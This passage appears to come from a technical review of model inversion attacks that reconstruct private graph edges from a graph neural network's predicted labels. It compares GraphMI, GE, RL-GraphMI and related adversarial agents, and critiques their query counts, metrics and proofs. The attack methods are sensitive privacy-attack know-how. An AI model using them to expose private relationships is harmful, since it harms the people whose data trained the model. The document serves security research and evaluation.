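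An agent that could also remove edges might do better. The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) describes ReWatt, an agent that alters graphs to mislead classifiers. ReWatt beat Dai and colleagues' agent, and its designers attribute this partly to a better balance between adding and removing edges. For reconstruction, the agent could first add edges up to the estimated number and then swap doubtful ones for others.

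Zhang and colleagues also don't compare RL-GraphMI with an agent that chooses edges at random, or one that tries random edges and keeps those that don't lower accuracy. Without such a baseline, it is hard to tell how much the Q-learning contributes.

### From a finished graph to a ranking

The algorithm returns a graph in which each pair of nodes either has an edge or doesn't. AUC and AP are computed from a ranking of node pairs, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they get one for RL-GraphMI.

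They could score every pair in the finished graph as 0 or 1 and count ties as half. AUC would then be

$$\frac{1+t-f}{2},$$

where $t$ is the share of true edges in the finished graph and $f$ is the share of non-edges that the agent wrongly added. On Cora, $f$ can be at most about 0.15%, because the graph has 5,429 edges and there are more than 3.6 million non-edges. The published AUC of 80.5 would mean that the agent had recovered about 61% of all citations exactly. This would be a remarkable result, much stronger than the same AUC from a ranking with graded scores.

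The published AP figures make this unlikely. If the AP calculation treats tied pairs as one group, as common software does, AP cannot exceed AUC for 0/1 scores that beat guessing. Yet it does on Citeseer and Brazil. If the calculation instead puts tied pairs in random order, AP on Cora should be about 87, but the reported figure is 79.2. (Both results are calculated for equal numbers of edges and non-edges, as in the published tests.)

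Zhang and colleagues therefore probably used some graded score. It could be the Q-value of each pair. It could also be the number of episodes in which the agent added the edge, although 100 episodes on Cora could cover at most 15% of the pairs, and all the others would be tied at zero. Or the score could come from an auto-encoder like GraphMI's, which might also have produced GE's scores. For the agent, its own encoder could supply the hidden vectors. A good AUC would then not show that the search had found a good graph, as with GE.

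### Agents designed to mislead GNNs

RL-GraphMI closely follows two earlier agents that had a different purpose. Dai and colleagues' agent, RL-S2V, adds or deletes a few edges in a known graph to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Like RL-GraphMI, it sees only predicted labels. It receives a reward only at the end of the episode, +1 if the classifier is wrong and −1 if it is right, which suits a short task with a clear definition of success. In the node classification tests, the agent made just one change and reduced accuracy on Cora to 71.2%, close to the 70.7% from trying every option.

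An attacker can reuse an agent trained with RL-S2V on new graphs without further queries. In one test, the target model counted the connected components of small random graphs. The agent's changes to new graphs of 15 to 20 nodes reduced the model's accuracy from 94.7% to 44.0%, while random changes reduced it to 78.0%. On new target nodes in Cora, the agent reduced accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%, and random deletions reduced it to 78.4%.

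RL-GraphMI gets no such benefit, because the attacker trains a new agent for each target model and the training itself uses up the queries. On four of the five datasets, the published query count is exactly 100 times the number of edges, which fits one query per edge in each of 100 episodes. An attacker could instead train an agent on public graphs with known edges, using their own GNNs as targets and rewarding each correct edge directly. They could then query the private model only at the end. Zhang and colleagues don't test this.

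Sun and colleagues' agent, NIPA, is the most closely related method. It adds fake nodes to a graph so that a model trained on it makes more mistakes. At each step, it picks a fake node, a second node to connect it to, and a label for the fake node. When the fake nodes equalled 10% of the original graph, a GCN's accuracy on Citeseer dropped from 77.3% to 62.0%. The best competing method, which used gradients, reduced it to 66.9%.

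Sun and colleagues introduced the two-valued reward at every step because their episodes were too long for a single reward at the end. NIPA gets +1 if the model's accuracy falls and −1 otherwise, so a tie earns −1. Zhang and colleagues' text describes the same rule for a rise in accuracy instead of a fall, but their formula gives +1 for a tie. They don't say whether the change was deliberate.

Sun and colleagues also calculated the rewards with a simulated classifier that the attacker trains, so NIPA can learn without querying the target. An attacker trying to reconstruct private edges can't use this approach directly, because they would need those edges to train an equivalent model.

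NIPA's reward also directly measures its attacker's goal, a drop in accuracy. In reconstruction, the goal is to find the right edges, and accuracy is only a proxy for it.

### Recovering faces with confidence scores

Reinforcement learning has worked better for reconstructing images, but with more informative feedback. Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, trained an agent to recover the faces of people a face-recognition model can identify. Their attacker sees the model's confidence score for every person.

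Like BREP-MI, the label-only attack by Kahla's group, the agent searches the input space of an image generator. It proposes a point, the generator turns the point into a face, and the target model scores the face. The reward combines the logarithm of the intended person's score with the logarithm of that person's lead over the next most likely person. If a new image raises the intended person's score from 1% to 2% without changing the predicted label, the first logarithm rises by 0.69, whereas RL-GraphMI would treat the two results as equal.

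Han and colleagues' episodes are also much simpler. By default, each episode has a single step, in which the agent proposes a complete image, so no early mistake can affect a later choice. They train a new agent for each person and run 40,000 episodes.

| Target model | Han and colleagues' agent, with confidence scores | BREP-MI, with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 65.9% | 58.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 80.4% | 72.9% |
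| Face.evoLVe | 79.3% | 72.1% |

The table gives the share of reconstructed faces that a separate classifier recognised as the right person, for models trained on celebrity photographs. The agent beat BREP-MI by seven or eight percentage points, but by only two points on a smaller dataset with 50 people. These results don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the confidence scores. But MIRROR, an earlier genetic-algorithm attack, also used confidence scores and did worse than BREP-MI on all three models, so extra information alone doesn't guarantee a better attack.

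The choice of learning algorithm also made a large difference. On Face.evoLVe, Han and colleagues' preferred algorithm, soft actor-critic, reached 79.3%, while DDPG, an older algorithm, reached 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues report results only for Q-learning. Dai and colleagues tried an actor-critic method on graphs in preliminary experiments but found Q-learning more stable.

### Agents since 2025

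No agent published in 2025 or 2026 appears to reconstruct a private graph from predicted labels. *PPO-MI* (2025) recovers images with a different learning algorithm from Han and colleagues', but its attacker still sees class probabilities. New agents for graphs are still trained to mislead classifiers. In *Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) train an agent that uses query results to choose the features of fake nodes. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) coordinates the choice of features with the choice of edges.

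*Rethinking Generative Reconstruction Attacks against Graph Neural Network Models* (2026) describes the closest recent attack on private graphs. The attacker pairs graphs with the labels that the target model predicts for them, then trains a generator to produce graphs that a second network can't distinguish from the real ones. The attack uses predicted labels, as RL-GraphMI does, but no agent chooses edges one at a time.

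The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) lists eight attacks that recover graphs or their properties, none of which uses reinforcement learning. The survey omits RL-GraphMI, so it could have omitted others.

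## Accuracy, queries and running time compared

Zhang and colleagues ran both hard-label attacks on five datasets and listed GraphMI's results alongside. GE estimates gradients from queries, while RL-GraphMI adds edges one at a time. GE has a higher AUC than RL-GraphMI on every dataset except Citeseer, and it uses fewer queries and less time on all five. The last column shows each attack's time divided by GraphMI's, calculated from the published times.

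| Dataset | Attack | AUC (%) | AP (%) | Queries | Seconds | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GraphMI | 86.8 | 88.3 | – | 29.0 | 1 |
| | GE | 84.5 | 86.2 | 10,000 | 760.9 | 26 |
| | RL-GraphMI | 80.5 | 79.2 | 270,800 | 5,870.6 | 202 |
| Citeseer | GraphMI | 87.8 | 88.5 | – | 30.1 | 1 |
| | GE | 86.5 | 87.3 | 10,000 | 787.6 | 26 |
| | RL-GraphMI | 87.5 | 88.2 | 473,200 | 6,082.7 | 202 |
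| Polblogs | GraphMI | 79.3 | 79.7 | – | 19.8 | 1 |
| | GE | 69.0 | 66.4 | 10,000 | 671.2 | 34 |
| | RL-GraphMI | 54.6 | 51.2 | 1,902,500 | 19,102.5 | 965 |
| USA | GraphMI | 80.6 | 81.3 | – | 28.4 | 1 |
| | GE | 66.7 | 66.9 | 10,000 | 780.4 | 27 |
| | RL-GraphMI | 55.2 | 53.1 | 1,359,900 | 11,044.1 | 389 |
| Brazil | GraphMI | 86.6 | 88.8 | – | 12.5 | 1 |
| | GE | 78.2 | 79.3 | 10,000 | 571.6 | 46 |
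| | RL-GraphMI | 74.9 | 76.3 | 103,800 | 3,389.3 | 271 |

On Citeseer, an attacker who sees only predicted labels appears to lose almost no accuracy. GE's AUC is 1.3 percentage points below GraphMI's, and RL-GraphMI's is 0.3 points below. The 0.3-point gap could easily be noise, because GraphMI's own AUC had a standard deviation of 0.6 points over five runs. Zhang and colleagues don't give standard deviations for the hard-label attacks.

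On Polblogs, the attacker's AUC drops sharply, from 79.3 to 69.0 with GE and to 54.6 with RL-GraphMI, which is barely better than guessing. The results on USA are about as poor. The losses on Brazil are smaller, at 8 and 12 points. None of these three graphs has node features, so the attacker depends more on the model.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that RL-GraphMI does better on graphs with fewer nodes and edges because the agent has less to search. The node counts don't support this. RL-GraphMI scores best on Citeseer, which has the most nodes of the five, and does worse on Polblogs and USA than on Cora, though both have fewer nodes. The edge counts fit better, since RL-GraphMI does worst on the two graphs with the most edges, where its episodes are longest. But those two graphs also lack features, and five datasets are too few to separate the effect of more edges from that of missing features.

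The small gap on Citeseer also depends on which GraphMI score one uses. GraphMI scored 78.1 on Citeseer in the 2023 re-run by Zhou and colleagues, and 78.9 in *Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations* (2022), which recovers edges from published explanations of a model's predictions. Both scores are about nine points below the 87.8 in the table. If the lower scores are right, the hard-label attacks beat GraphMI, a white-box attack, by eight or nine points with much less information, which would be strange. Neither paper re-ran the hard-label attacks, so there is no second measurement of those attacks.

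### Running time

On Cora, GraphMI takes 29 seconds on one GPU, GE takes almost 13 minutes and RL-GraphMI takes 98 minutes. RL-GraphMI's longest run is on Polblogs, at 5.3 hours.

Zhang and colleagues give the computational complexity as $N^2T$ for GraphMI, $N^2qT$ for GE and $N^2\Delta T$ for RL-GraphMI, where $N$ is the number of nodes, $T$ is the number of steps or episodes, $q$ is the number of directions per step and $\Delta$ is the number of edges. With $T = 100$ for all three, GE should take 100 times as long as GraphMI, and on Cora RL-GraphMI should take 5,429 times as long. The measured slowdowns are much smaller, at 26 times for GE and 202 times for RL-GraphMI.

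One reason may be that GraphMI has to calculate an exact gradient at each step, which takes longer than just running the model. Steps whose running time doesn't depend on the size of the graph also seem to take up much of the total at this scale. Cora has 430 times as many pairs of nodes as Brazil, but GE takes only 1.3 times as long on it. On much larger graphs, the $N^2$ term would presumably start to account for most of the running time.

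These times also assume that the attacker runs the model on their own GPU. If they instead queried an online service and waited a tenth of a second for each reply, GE's 10,000 queries would take 17 minutes and RL-GraphMI's 1.9 million queries on Polblogs would take 53 hours (calculated). An attacker using GE could shorten the wait by sending all the queries for one step together, because the directions don't depend on each other. RL-GraphMI trains on each answer before it chooses the next edge, so it can't do this without changes to the algorithm.

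GE sends much more data than RL-GraphMI, a difference the table doesn't show. Each GE query on Cora contains a weight for each of the 3.7 million node pairs, or about 15 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so 10,000 queries would take almost 150 gigabytes. An RL-GraphMI query is a list of at most 5,429 edges, and the whole attack would send about 6 gigabytes at the published query count (both totals are calculated and leave out the node features). An operator who limits the amount of data rather than the number of requests would therefore stop GE first.

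### Query counts that do not match the methods

The published query count for GE is 10,000 on every dataset, which equals 100 directions times 100 steps. But each direction takes two queries, so the total should be 20,000. Zhang and colleagues describe $q$ as the number of queries used to estimate the gradient, but in their formula it is the number of directions.

RL-GraphMI's query count matches one query per edge in each of 100 episodes on every dataset except Cora. Cora has 5,429 edges, which would require 542,900 queries, but the published figure is 270,800, which is 100 times its number of nodes (2,708).

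The running times don't show which query count for Cora is right. RL-GraphMI took 0.022 seconds per query if it made 270,800 queries, and 0.011 seconds if it made 542,900. Both are within the range for the other four datasets, from 0.008 seconds on USA to 0.033 on Brazil.

GE needs fewer queries than RL-GraphMI with either the published or the recalculated figures. On Cora, both counts double when recalculated, so RL-GraphMI still uses about 27 times as many queries as GE. On the other datasets, only GE's count doubles, which halves the ratio. On Polblogs, for example, it would fall from 190 to 95.

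### Attacks that need no queries

The attacker already has every node's features and known label, and can use them to rank pairs of nodes without querying the model. Attribute similarity, which compares only the features (each node's word list), scores 80.3 on Cora, 4.2 points below GE and 0.2 below RL-GraphMI. On Citeseer it scores 88.9, higher than GE and slightly higher than RL-GraphMI, which makes 473,200 queries there.

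Attribute similarity is also a weak baseline, because it ignores the known labels that both hard-label attacks use. The no-model baseline of Zhou and colleagues combines features with known labels, and their 2026 paper also tests the labels alone. The table gives the AUC, in percent, for these baselines and the hard-label attacks.

| Dataset | Features only (Zhang and colleagues) | Known labels only (Zhou and colleagues) | Features and known labels (Zhou and colleagues) | GE | RL-GraphMI |
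|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.3 | 81.5 | 84.9 | 84.5 | 80.5 |
| Citeseer | 88.9 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 86.5 | 87.5 |
| Polblogs | – | 70.5 | – | 69.0 | 54.6 |
| USA | – | 72.8 | – | 66.7 | 55.2 |
| Brazil | – | 61.3 | – | 78.2 | 74.9 |

Brazil is the only dataset where the hard-label attacks beat the best attack without queries. GE leads there by 17 points and RL-GraphMI by 14. On Polblogs and USA, checking whether two nodes have the same known label works better than either hard-label attack, and it beats RL-GraphMI by 16 and 18 points respectively. RL-GraphMI has those labels too, so its ranking is worse than the one it could have produced from the labels alone.

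The columns come from different experiments, so small differences mean little. For example, Zhang's group counts 5,429 edges on Cora, while Zhou's counts 5,278. Zhou and colleagues also have a second table, for a different target model, where features and known labels score 89.2 on Cora instead of 84.9. Neither score depends on the target model, so the two should be about the same, and it is unclear whether GE matches the baseline on Cora or is almost five points behind. The gaps on USA and Brazil are too large to explain this way, since known labels score 75.0 and 60.1 there in the second table.

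The results are similar against Zhang and colleagues' own baselines on the featureless graphs. GE beats their adaptation of the 2015 model inversion attack by only 0.2 points on Polblogs, and beats embedding similarity by 1.9 points on USA. RL-GraphMI scores below both baselines on both datasets.

### The missing ablation

The published scores on Cora and Citeseer therefore don't show whether the attacker learned anything new from the predicted labels. An attack could extract real information from its queries and still score below a simple baseline because it uses the features poorly.

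GE's AUC on Cora fell to 61 when the target model was trained with strong differential privacy, far below the 80.3 that features alone achieve. Like the tests of $q$, this suggests that the target model matters to GE, but an auto-encoder that uses the target's weights could also produce this result.

One could settle the question by running each attack again with only the model's predictions changed. The attacker could query a GNN trained on the same nodes with randomly rewired edges, keeping the features, known labels, edge density and post-processing the same. Any fall in AUC would measure how much the private edges had contributed through the queries. An even simpler test, which Zhang and colleagues did not try, would be to run GE without queries, leaving only the penalties and any post-processing. The equivalent for RL-GraphMI would be to give the agent random rewards.

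The closest published result is for SLAPS, which *Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations* uses as a baseline. SLAPS uses the features and known labels but has no access to the target. It trains its own GNN while learning a graph that helps this GNN predict the labels. On Cora it scored 73.6, compared with 79.9 for feature similarity and 85.6 for GraphMI in the same experiments.

SLAPS shows that a graph can be good for predicting labels without reliably indicating the real edges. GraphMI's 12-point lead over SLAPS suggests that the target's weights help recover those edges. However, the two methods differ in many other ways, and GraphMI uses the weights directly, so this comparison can't replace an ablation of the hard-label attacks.

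### Precision on the whole graph

Zhang and colleagues' tests use equal numbers of edges and non-edges, but a real attacker has to search the whole graph. Cora has 5,429 edges among 3,665,278 node pairs, so there are about 674 non-edges for every edge.

An attacker who flags every pair above some score might catch 76% of the edges and wrongly flag 24% of the non-edges. These rates are illustrative, but they fit GE's AUC of about 0.845 if the scores of edges and non-edges follow bell curves of equal width. In the balanced test, 76% of the flagged pairs would be real edges. On the whole graph, the attacker would flag 4,126 edges and 878,364 non-edges, so only about 0.5% of the flagged pairs would be real edges. That is one in 214, compared with one in 675 for pairs picked at random.

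The next table repeats this calculation for GE on all five datasets, each at the threshold where the share of edges missed equals the share of non-edges wrongly flagged.

| Dataset | Edge density | GE's AUC (%) | Flagged pairs that are edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.15% | 84.5 | 0.5% |
| Citeseer | 0.09% | 86.5 | 0.3% |
| Polblogs | 1.7% | 69.0 | 3% |
| USA | 1.9% | 66.7 | 3% |
| Brazil | 12% | 78.2 | 25% |

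GE has its highest AUC on Citeseer, but a flagged pair is least likely to be an edge there. Its AUC is lower on Brazil, yet a quarter of the flagged pairs would be real routes, mostly because one in eight of all pairs is a route. AUC is useful for comparing attacks on the same graph, but it can't show which graph is at greater risk.

The known labels give a similar result on Cora without any queries. About 81% of Cora's edges join papers in the same subfield, and about 18% of unconnected pairs are also in the same subfield. If the attacker flagged every same-subfield pair, 0.6% of them would be edges (calculated from the published AUC and the share of edges within a subfield). That is slightly better than GE's result at the illustrative threshold.

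Mattos, Huang and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism of research on link prediction, the task of predicting missing edges from the known part of a graph, in *Attribute-Enhanced Similarity Ranking for Sparse Link Prediction*. They point out that the two nodes in a randomly chosen unconnected pair usually belong to different communities, which makes the pair easy to recognise as unconnected. Unconnected pairs within a community are harder to recognise, and a small random sample contains few of them.

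In one example, a graph has 100,000 edges and 99.9 million non-edges, and a bad model ranks one million of the non-edges above every real edge. A balanced test, which uses equal numbers of edges and non-edges, would include only about 1,000 of those one million, and the model would score 0.99 on AUC and about 0.95 on AP. On all pairs, its AP would be about 0.05.

Mattos and colleagues also tested real link predictors against all of Cora's non-edges. Five GNN-based methods reached an AP of 1.2% to 2.9%, and their own method, Gelato, reached 3.9%. These methods learned from 85% of the true edges, whereas a reconstruction attacker starts with none. The test was harder in one respect, because only the 10% of edges held out for testing counted as correct, and an attacker looking for all the edges has about ten times as many to find. Even so, GE would probably score far below its 86.2% AP on Cora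 if it were tested on all pairs.

Sampling so few non-edges can also make the scores unstable. In *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (2015), results for one network stayed stable when the test kept only 1% of the non-edges, but three other networks needed 10%. Zhang and colleagues' test keeps about 0.15% on Cora. This is a minor problem for AUC, because the sample still contains thousands of pairs. The sampling error in one run should be about 0.4 points on Cora and 1 point on Brazil (calculated), much smaller than most of the gaps between attacks.

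### The top of the ranking

An attacker has an estimate of the edge density, so on Cora they could flag only the 5,429 highest-scoring pairs instead of 880,000. With the same bell curves as before, about 330 of those 5,429 pairs, or 6%, would be edges.

That number depends heavily on the bell curves, because rankings with the same AUC can differ in how accurate their top pairs are. For example, one ranking might put 84.5% of the edges first, then all the non-edges, then the remaining edges. Its AUC is 0.845, and 84.5% of its top 5,429 pairs are edges. Another might put 15.5% of the non-edges first, then all the edges, then the remaining non-edges. Its AUC is also 0.845, but its top 5,429 pairs contain no edges.

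With balanced sampling, AP mostly doesn't help to tell these cases apart, although it normally would because it gives more weight to the top of the ranking. If 5,429 non-edges came first in an otherwise perfect ranking of Cora, only about eight of them would be in the test, and AP would fall by about one point (calculated). GE could therefore have its published AP of 86.2 even if all its top candidates were wrong.

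*GraphMI* justifies using AUC and AP on the grounds that the attack is unsupervised, so the attacker can't find a threshold for a definite prediction. But the attacks already use the estimated density to decide how many edges to include. GraphMI samples a graph with the estimated number of edges, and RL-GraphMI stops when it has added that many. Zhang and colleagues could have counted how many edges in these finished graphs were real, but they don't report this number, which would be the most useful one for someone worried about their own friendships being exposed.

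### Similar graphs with different edges

Zhang and colleagues compare GraphMI's finished graph with the original only as a whole. Besides the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel and betweenness centrality, they compare the distributions of three other statistics: the number of neighbours per node, how often a node's neighbours are connected to each other, and closeness centrality, which measures how near a node is to all the others. On Cora, the number of neighbours scored 93.2% and the other two scored 99.9%. There are no such scores for GE or RL-GraphMI.

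None of these measures checks which nodes are connected to each other. For example, if the true graph is the path 1–2–3–4 and an attack returns the path 3–1–4–2, both graphs have two nodes with one neighbour and two nodes with two neighbours, and all their other distributions match as well. But the second path connects only the three pairs that are unconnected in the first, so every edge is wrong.

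The same thing can happen on a large graph. If the names of all the papers in Cora were shuffled and the pattern of citations left alone, all four distributions would match the original perfectly, but on average only 8 of the 5,429 edges would join the right papers (calculated). The kernel score would also be perfect, unless the kernel included the papers' subfields. In that case, shuffling names within each subfield would still produce a perfect score.

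In the published scores, graph-level similarity can also differ widely when edge recovery is nearly the same. GraphMI's AUC is 86.8 on Cora and 86.6 on Brazil, but its match for closeness centrality is 99.9% on Cora and 77.6% on Brazil. A high graph-level score could matter if the overall structure is itself confidential, for example how tightly connected a company's customers are, but it is very weak evidence that an attacker has identified any particular friendship.

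## Which edges can be recovered, and where the information comes from

An attacker can identify a particular private edge only if something they can see depends on it. In both of Zhang and colleagues' hard-label attacks, the attacker supplies the graph, so information about the private edges can come only from the features, the known labels, the trained weights and the density estimate. The density estimate gives the number of edges but not their positions.

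### Three routes to the private edges

When connected nodes tend to be alike, the attacker can infer something about the edges from features and labels, which it has before sending any query. The model's answers to queries also carry information about the private edges, because training on those edges affects the weights that produce the answers.

Zhou and colleagues state the general limit in their 2026 paper as

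$$I(A;\hat{A}) \le I(A;\mathcal{K}),$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the reconstruction, $\mathcal{K}$ is everything the attacker knows and $I$ is mutual information. Clever processing can't add information about the edges that $\mathcal{K}$ lacks. In a hard-label attack, more queries enlarge $\mathcal{K}$, but they can never reveal more about the edges than the full weights would.

The weights have ample capacity for this information. A two-layer GCN with 16 hidden units has 23,040 weights on Cora, or about 737,000 bits at 32 bits each (calculated). But some edges hardly affect the weights. The training loss covers only the labelled nodes, which were 10% of the total in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and a two-layer GCN computes each node's output only from nodes within two steps of it. The model therefore passes information along an edge during training only if one end is a labelled node or a neighbour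 of one.

If both ends of an edge have four neighbours, which is Cora's average, and none in common, the chance that the edge plays no such part is $0.9^8$, or 43% (calculated). The share across the whole graph is probably lower, because many edges belong to papers with far more than four neighbours. An unused edge can still have a faint effect by changing the degree of a node two steps from a labelled one. If it doesn't, the weights would be the same without it, and the attacker would have to infer the edge from the features, the labels and any general patterns the model learned from other edges.

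On Cora, the model's weights seem to add fairly little information about the edges. In Zhou and colleagues' white-box tests, MC-GRA reached an AUC of 89.5 against a working GCN and 87.8 against a six-layer GCN that classified only 24.8% of nodes correctly.

Without node features, GraphMI scored 80.2 on Cora and 75.9 on Citeseer, slightly below the 81.5 and 77.9 that the labels give on their own. MC-GRA scored 86.4 and 85.3 with the same information, so the weights appear to contain something about the edges that the labels don't.

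### Two graphs that no attacker can tell apart

In this example for the toy GCN, nodes 1 and 2 have features (1, 0), and nodes 3 and 4 have features (0, 0.5). One graph has edges 1–3 and 2–4, and the other has edges 1–4 and 2–3, so they share no edges.

In both graphs, every node has one neighbour of the other type. The first layer gives all four nodes the vector (0.5, 0.25), and the second layer leaves it unchanged. Every node gets a probability of 0.56 for class A, so both graphs produce the labels A, A, A, A.

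White-box access wouldn't help here, because the hidden vectors and probabilities are identical too. Training would also produce the same weights on either graph if it started from the same initial weights and involved no randomness. An attacker has no reason to prefer one graph, and any edge they choose has a 50% chance of being wrong.

Exact ties like this should be rare on Cora, because two papers seldom contain exactly the same words. But ties in the predicted labels alone are much more common, as the first toy example showed.

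### How many bits the labels hold

Cora has 2,708 nodes and seven classes, so its label vector can hold at most $2{,}708 \times \log_2 7$, or about 7,600 bits. Identifying its 5,429 edges among 3,665,278 node pairs takes about 58,850 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose them. Even if the labels encoded only edges, they could supply at most about 13% of the information needed to identify them all (bit counts and percentage are calculated).

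This limit applies only to the label route. Features and weights also carry information, so the calculation doesn't rule out a full reconstruction. The predicted labels returned by queries aren't subject to the same total either. Each answer holds at most 7,600 bits, but 10,000 answers could hold up to 76 million, and the limit is then the information in the weights.

Zhou and colleagues estimate that Cora's labels contain at most 1,905 nats, or about 2,750 bits, of information about its edges. They assume that the probability of an edge depends only on whether the two nodes share a class, then add up the information for every pair. But the probabilities they use imply only about 3,050 edges, while their version of Cora has 5,278. With the right number of edges, the limit is about 7,200 bits (calculated), only slightly below the simple limit set by the number of labels and classes. Their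 limit for Polblogs, 12,210 nats, is not useful because 1,490 labels with two classes can hold at most 1,033 nats.

### Edges that change predictions

Zhang and colleagues define the influence of an edge as the accuracy the trained model loses when someone removes that edge from its input:

$$\mathcal{I}(e)=\mathrm{ACC}(f,A,X)-\mathrm{ACC}(f,A_{-e},X).$$

The original toy graph has edges 1–2 and 3–4. Removing 1–2 makes the model misclassify node 2, which lowers accuracy from 4/4 to 3/4, so this edge has an influence of 0.25. Removing 3–4 changes no labels, so its influence is zero. GraphMI's first gradient step also detected 1–2 but not 3–4.

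They prove that if one edge has more influence than another, an attacker's advantage on it is at least as great. Advantage here means the chance of correctly inferring the edge, minus one half. The proof starts from a 2016 lemma by Wu, Fredrikson, Jha and Naughton that when the secret is a single yes-or-no feature, the best possible advantage equals the probability that changing the feature changes the model's output.

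Let $p$ be the probability that the model classifies a node correctly with the edge, and $q$ the probability without it. Zhang and colleagues write the advantage as the chance that exactly one of the two predictions is correct:

$$\mathrm{Adv}=p(1-q)+q(1-p).$$

They then substitute $x=p-q$, which is the influence, and $y=p+q$. This gives

$$\mathrm{Adv}=y+\frac{x^2-y^2}{2},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Adv}}{\partial x}=x.$$

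Since the edge helps accuracy, $x$ is at least zero, so the advantage never falls as influence rises.

The first formula treats the two predictions as independent, but the model makes both on almost the same graph and they nearly always agree. Suppose accuracy is 80% and removing an edge changes no predictions. The formula gives an advantage of $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=0.32$, whereas the lemma gives zero.

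The derivative also holds $p+q$ fixed, but for different edges in one graph, $p$ is always the accuracy on the full graph and only $q$ varies. The conclusion still holds if accuracy is above 50%, because the advantage is $p-(2p-1)q$, which then rises as $q$ falls. Below 50%, the formula would imply that influential edges are harder to infer.

Influence can also miss label changes that an attacker could use. If removing an edge makes one node's predicted label correct and another's incorrect, the edge's influence is zero even though both labels have changed. The lemma assumes that the attacker is missing only one feature, but an attacker reconstructing a graph is missing all the other edges too. It is still reasonable to think that influential edges are easier to find, but the proof doesn't establish this.

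Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on Cora. Measuring each edge's influence exactly would have taken too long, so they averaged the edge rankings from published attacks that remove edges to reduce accuracy. GraphMI reached an AUC of nearly 1.00 for the top 5% of edges (about 271), compared with 0.87 for all edges.

This result is for the white-box attack, which uses exact gradients, and there is no equivalent result for GE or RL-GraphMI. The influential edges may also be easy to find because, on Cora, an edge that helps the model probably joins two papers from the same subfield, which often use similar words. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well feature similarity alone ranks these 271 edges.

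### Why it helps if neighbours are alike

Homophily is the tendency of edges to join similar nodes. In a friendship network, for example, most edges might join people of similar ages. Heterophily is the tendency of edges to join dissimilar nodes, as in a dating site's network of matches, where most edges might join a man and a woman.

The attacks work best with homophily because a GCN averages each node with its neighbours. Joining two nodes of the same class usually moves both predictions towards the known label, while joining nodes of different classes moves at least one prediction away from its label. Both the cross-entropy and the error rate therefore tend to be lower when edges join nodes of the same class. GraphMI's smoothness penalty and auto-encoder add to this bias towards edges between similar nodes.

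In a heterophilous graph, these preferences favour the wrong pairs. A model trained on such a graph might learn to use neighbours from other classes effectively, so the true edges could improve its predictions, but the smoothness penalty would still count against them.

The number and sizes of the classes also matter. If the attacker ranks pairs only by whether their labels match, the formula for 0/1 scores again gives an AUC of $(1+h-s)/2$, where $h$ is the share of edges within a class and $s$ is the share of non-edges within a class. Cora has $h = 0.81$ and $s = 0.18$, so its AUC is 0.815. Polblogs has a higher $h$ of 0.91, but it has only two classes, so about half of its non-edges also match and its AUC is only 0.705. Both results agree with the measured values and contradict Zhou and colleagues' statement that the AUC from labels falls steadily as homophily falls.

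### What leaks on nine graphs

Zhou and colleagues measured how well each kind of information reveals edges without optimisation. They scored each pair of nodes by the inner product of the nodes' features, labels, hidden vectors or class probabilities, and calculated AUC over all pairs. They used two-layer models with 16 hidden units, trained for 200 epochs.

The table gives their results in percent. Besides the GCN, it includes GPR-GNN, a design that can handle heterophily better. GPR-GNN first computes a vector for each node from its own features, then mixes in vectors from nodes at different distances, with a learned weight for each distance.

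| Dataset | Edges within a class | Features | Labels | Hidden vectors, GCN | Class probabilities, GCN | Hidden vectors, GPR-GNN | Class probabilities, GPR-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polblogs | 91% | – | 70.5 | 76.3 | 77.2 | 84.9 | 80.2 |
| Cora | 81% | 78.1 | 81.5 | 76.6 | 71.2 | 66.3 | 50.0 |
| Citeseer | 74% | 88.1 | 77.9 | 76.0 | 74.3 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| USA | 70% | – | 72.8 | 85.0 | 82.6 | 62.8 | 27.5 |
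| AIDS | 51% | 52.1 | 53.6 | 58.4 | 56.1 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| Brazil | 45% | – | 61.3 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 81.5 | 52.8 |
| Wisconsin | 19% | 62.6 | 42.4 | 57.4 | 57.2 | 43.3 | 40.7 |
| Texas | 13% | 56.1 | 34.7 | 35.3 | 27.0 | 75.7 | 66.0 |
| Cornell | 9% | 62.6 | 42.2 | 34.6 | 31.6 | 49.3 | 44.8 |

(The features and labels columns come from the GCN experiments. The GPR-GNN experiments gave slightly different values on some datasets.)

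On Cora and Citeseer, the GCN's hidden vectors and class probabilities reveal less about the private edges than the features and labels that the attacker already has. On the three featureless graphs, the hidden vectors outperform the labels by 6 points on Polblogs, 12 on USA and 14 on Brazil. These vectors come from running the model on the private graph, so a hard-label attacker who supplies the graph doesn't receive them.

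Texas, Cornell and Wisconsin are networks of university web pages with strong heterophily. Several of their scores are far below 50, which means the ranking is informative but inverted. Ranking by the GCN's class probabilities scores 27.0 on Texas, and an attacker who reversed it would score 73.0.

Combining scores can still leave the ranking reversed. On Cornell, features alone score 62.6, but averaging them with the GCN's hidden vectors, its class probabilities and the labels gives 32.8. Zhou and colleagues' attack, using the same four kinds of information, scored 67.4. Reversing the averaged ranking would have given 67.2 (calculated), so the main difficulty on Cornell may be knowing whether higher-ranked pairs are more or less likely to be connected.

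Zhou and colleagues also prove that heterophily can reveal edges. Suppose an edge has probability $p_{\text{in}}$ within a class and $p_{\text{out}}$ between classes. If $\alpha$ is the chance that two random nodes share a class, their labels contain at least

$$2\alpha(1-\alpha)(p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{out}})^2$$

nats of information about whether an edge joins them. Because the difference is squared, the guaranteed minimum is the same for homophily and heterophily of equal strength. The true amounts can differ, though, and the numerical check on Texas contains an error: the supposed minimum, 0.00011, is larger than the supposed exact value, 0.000068.

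### The same graph with a different model

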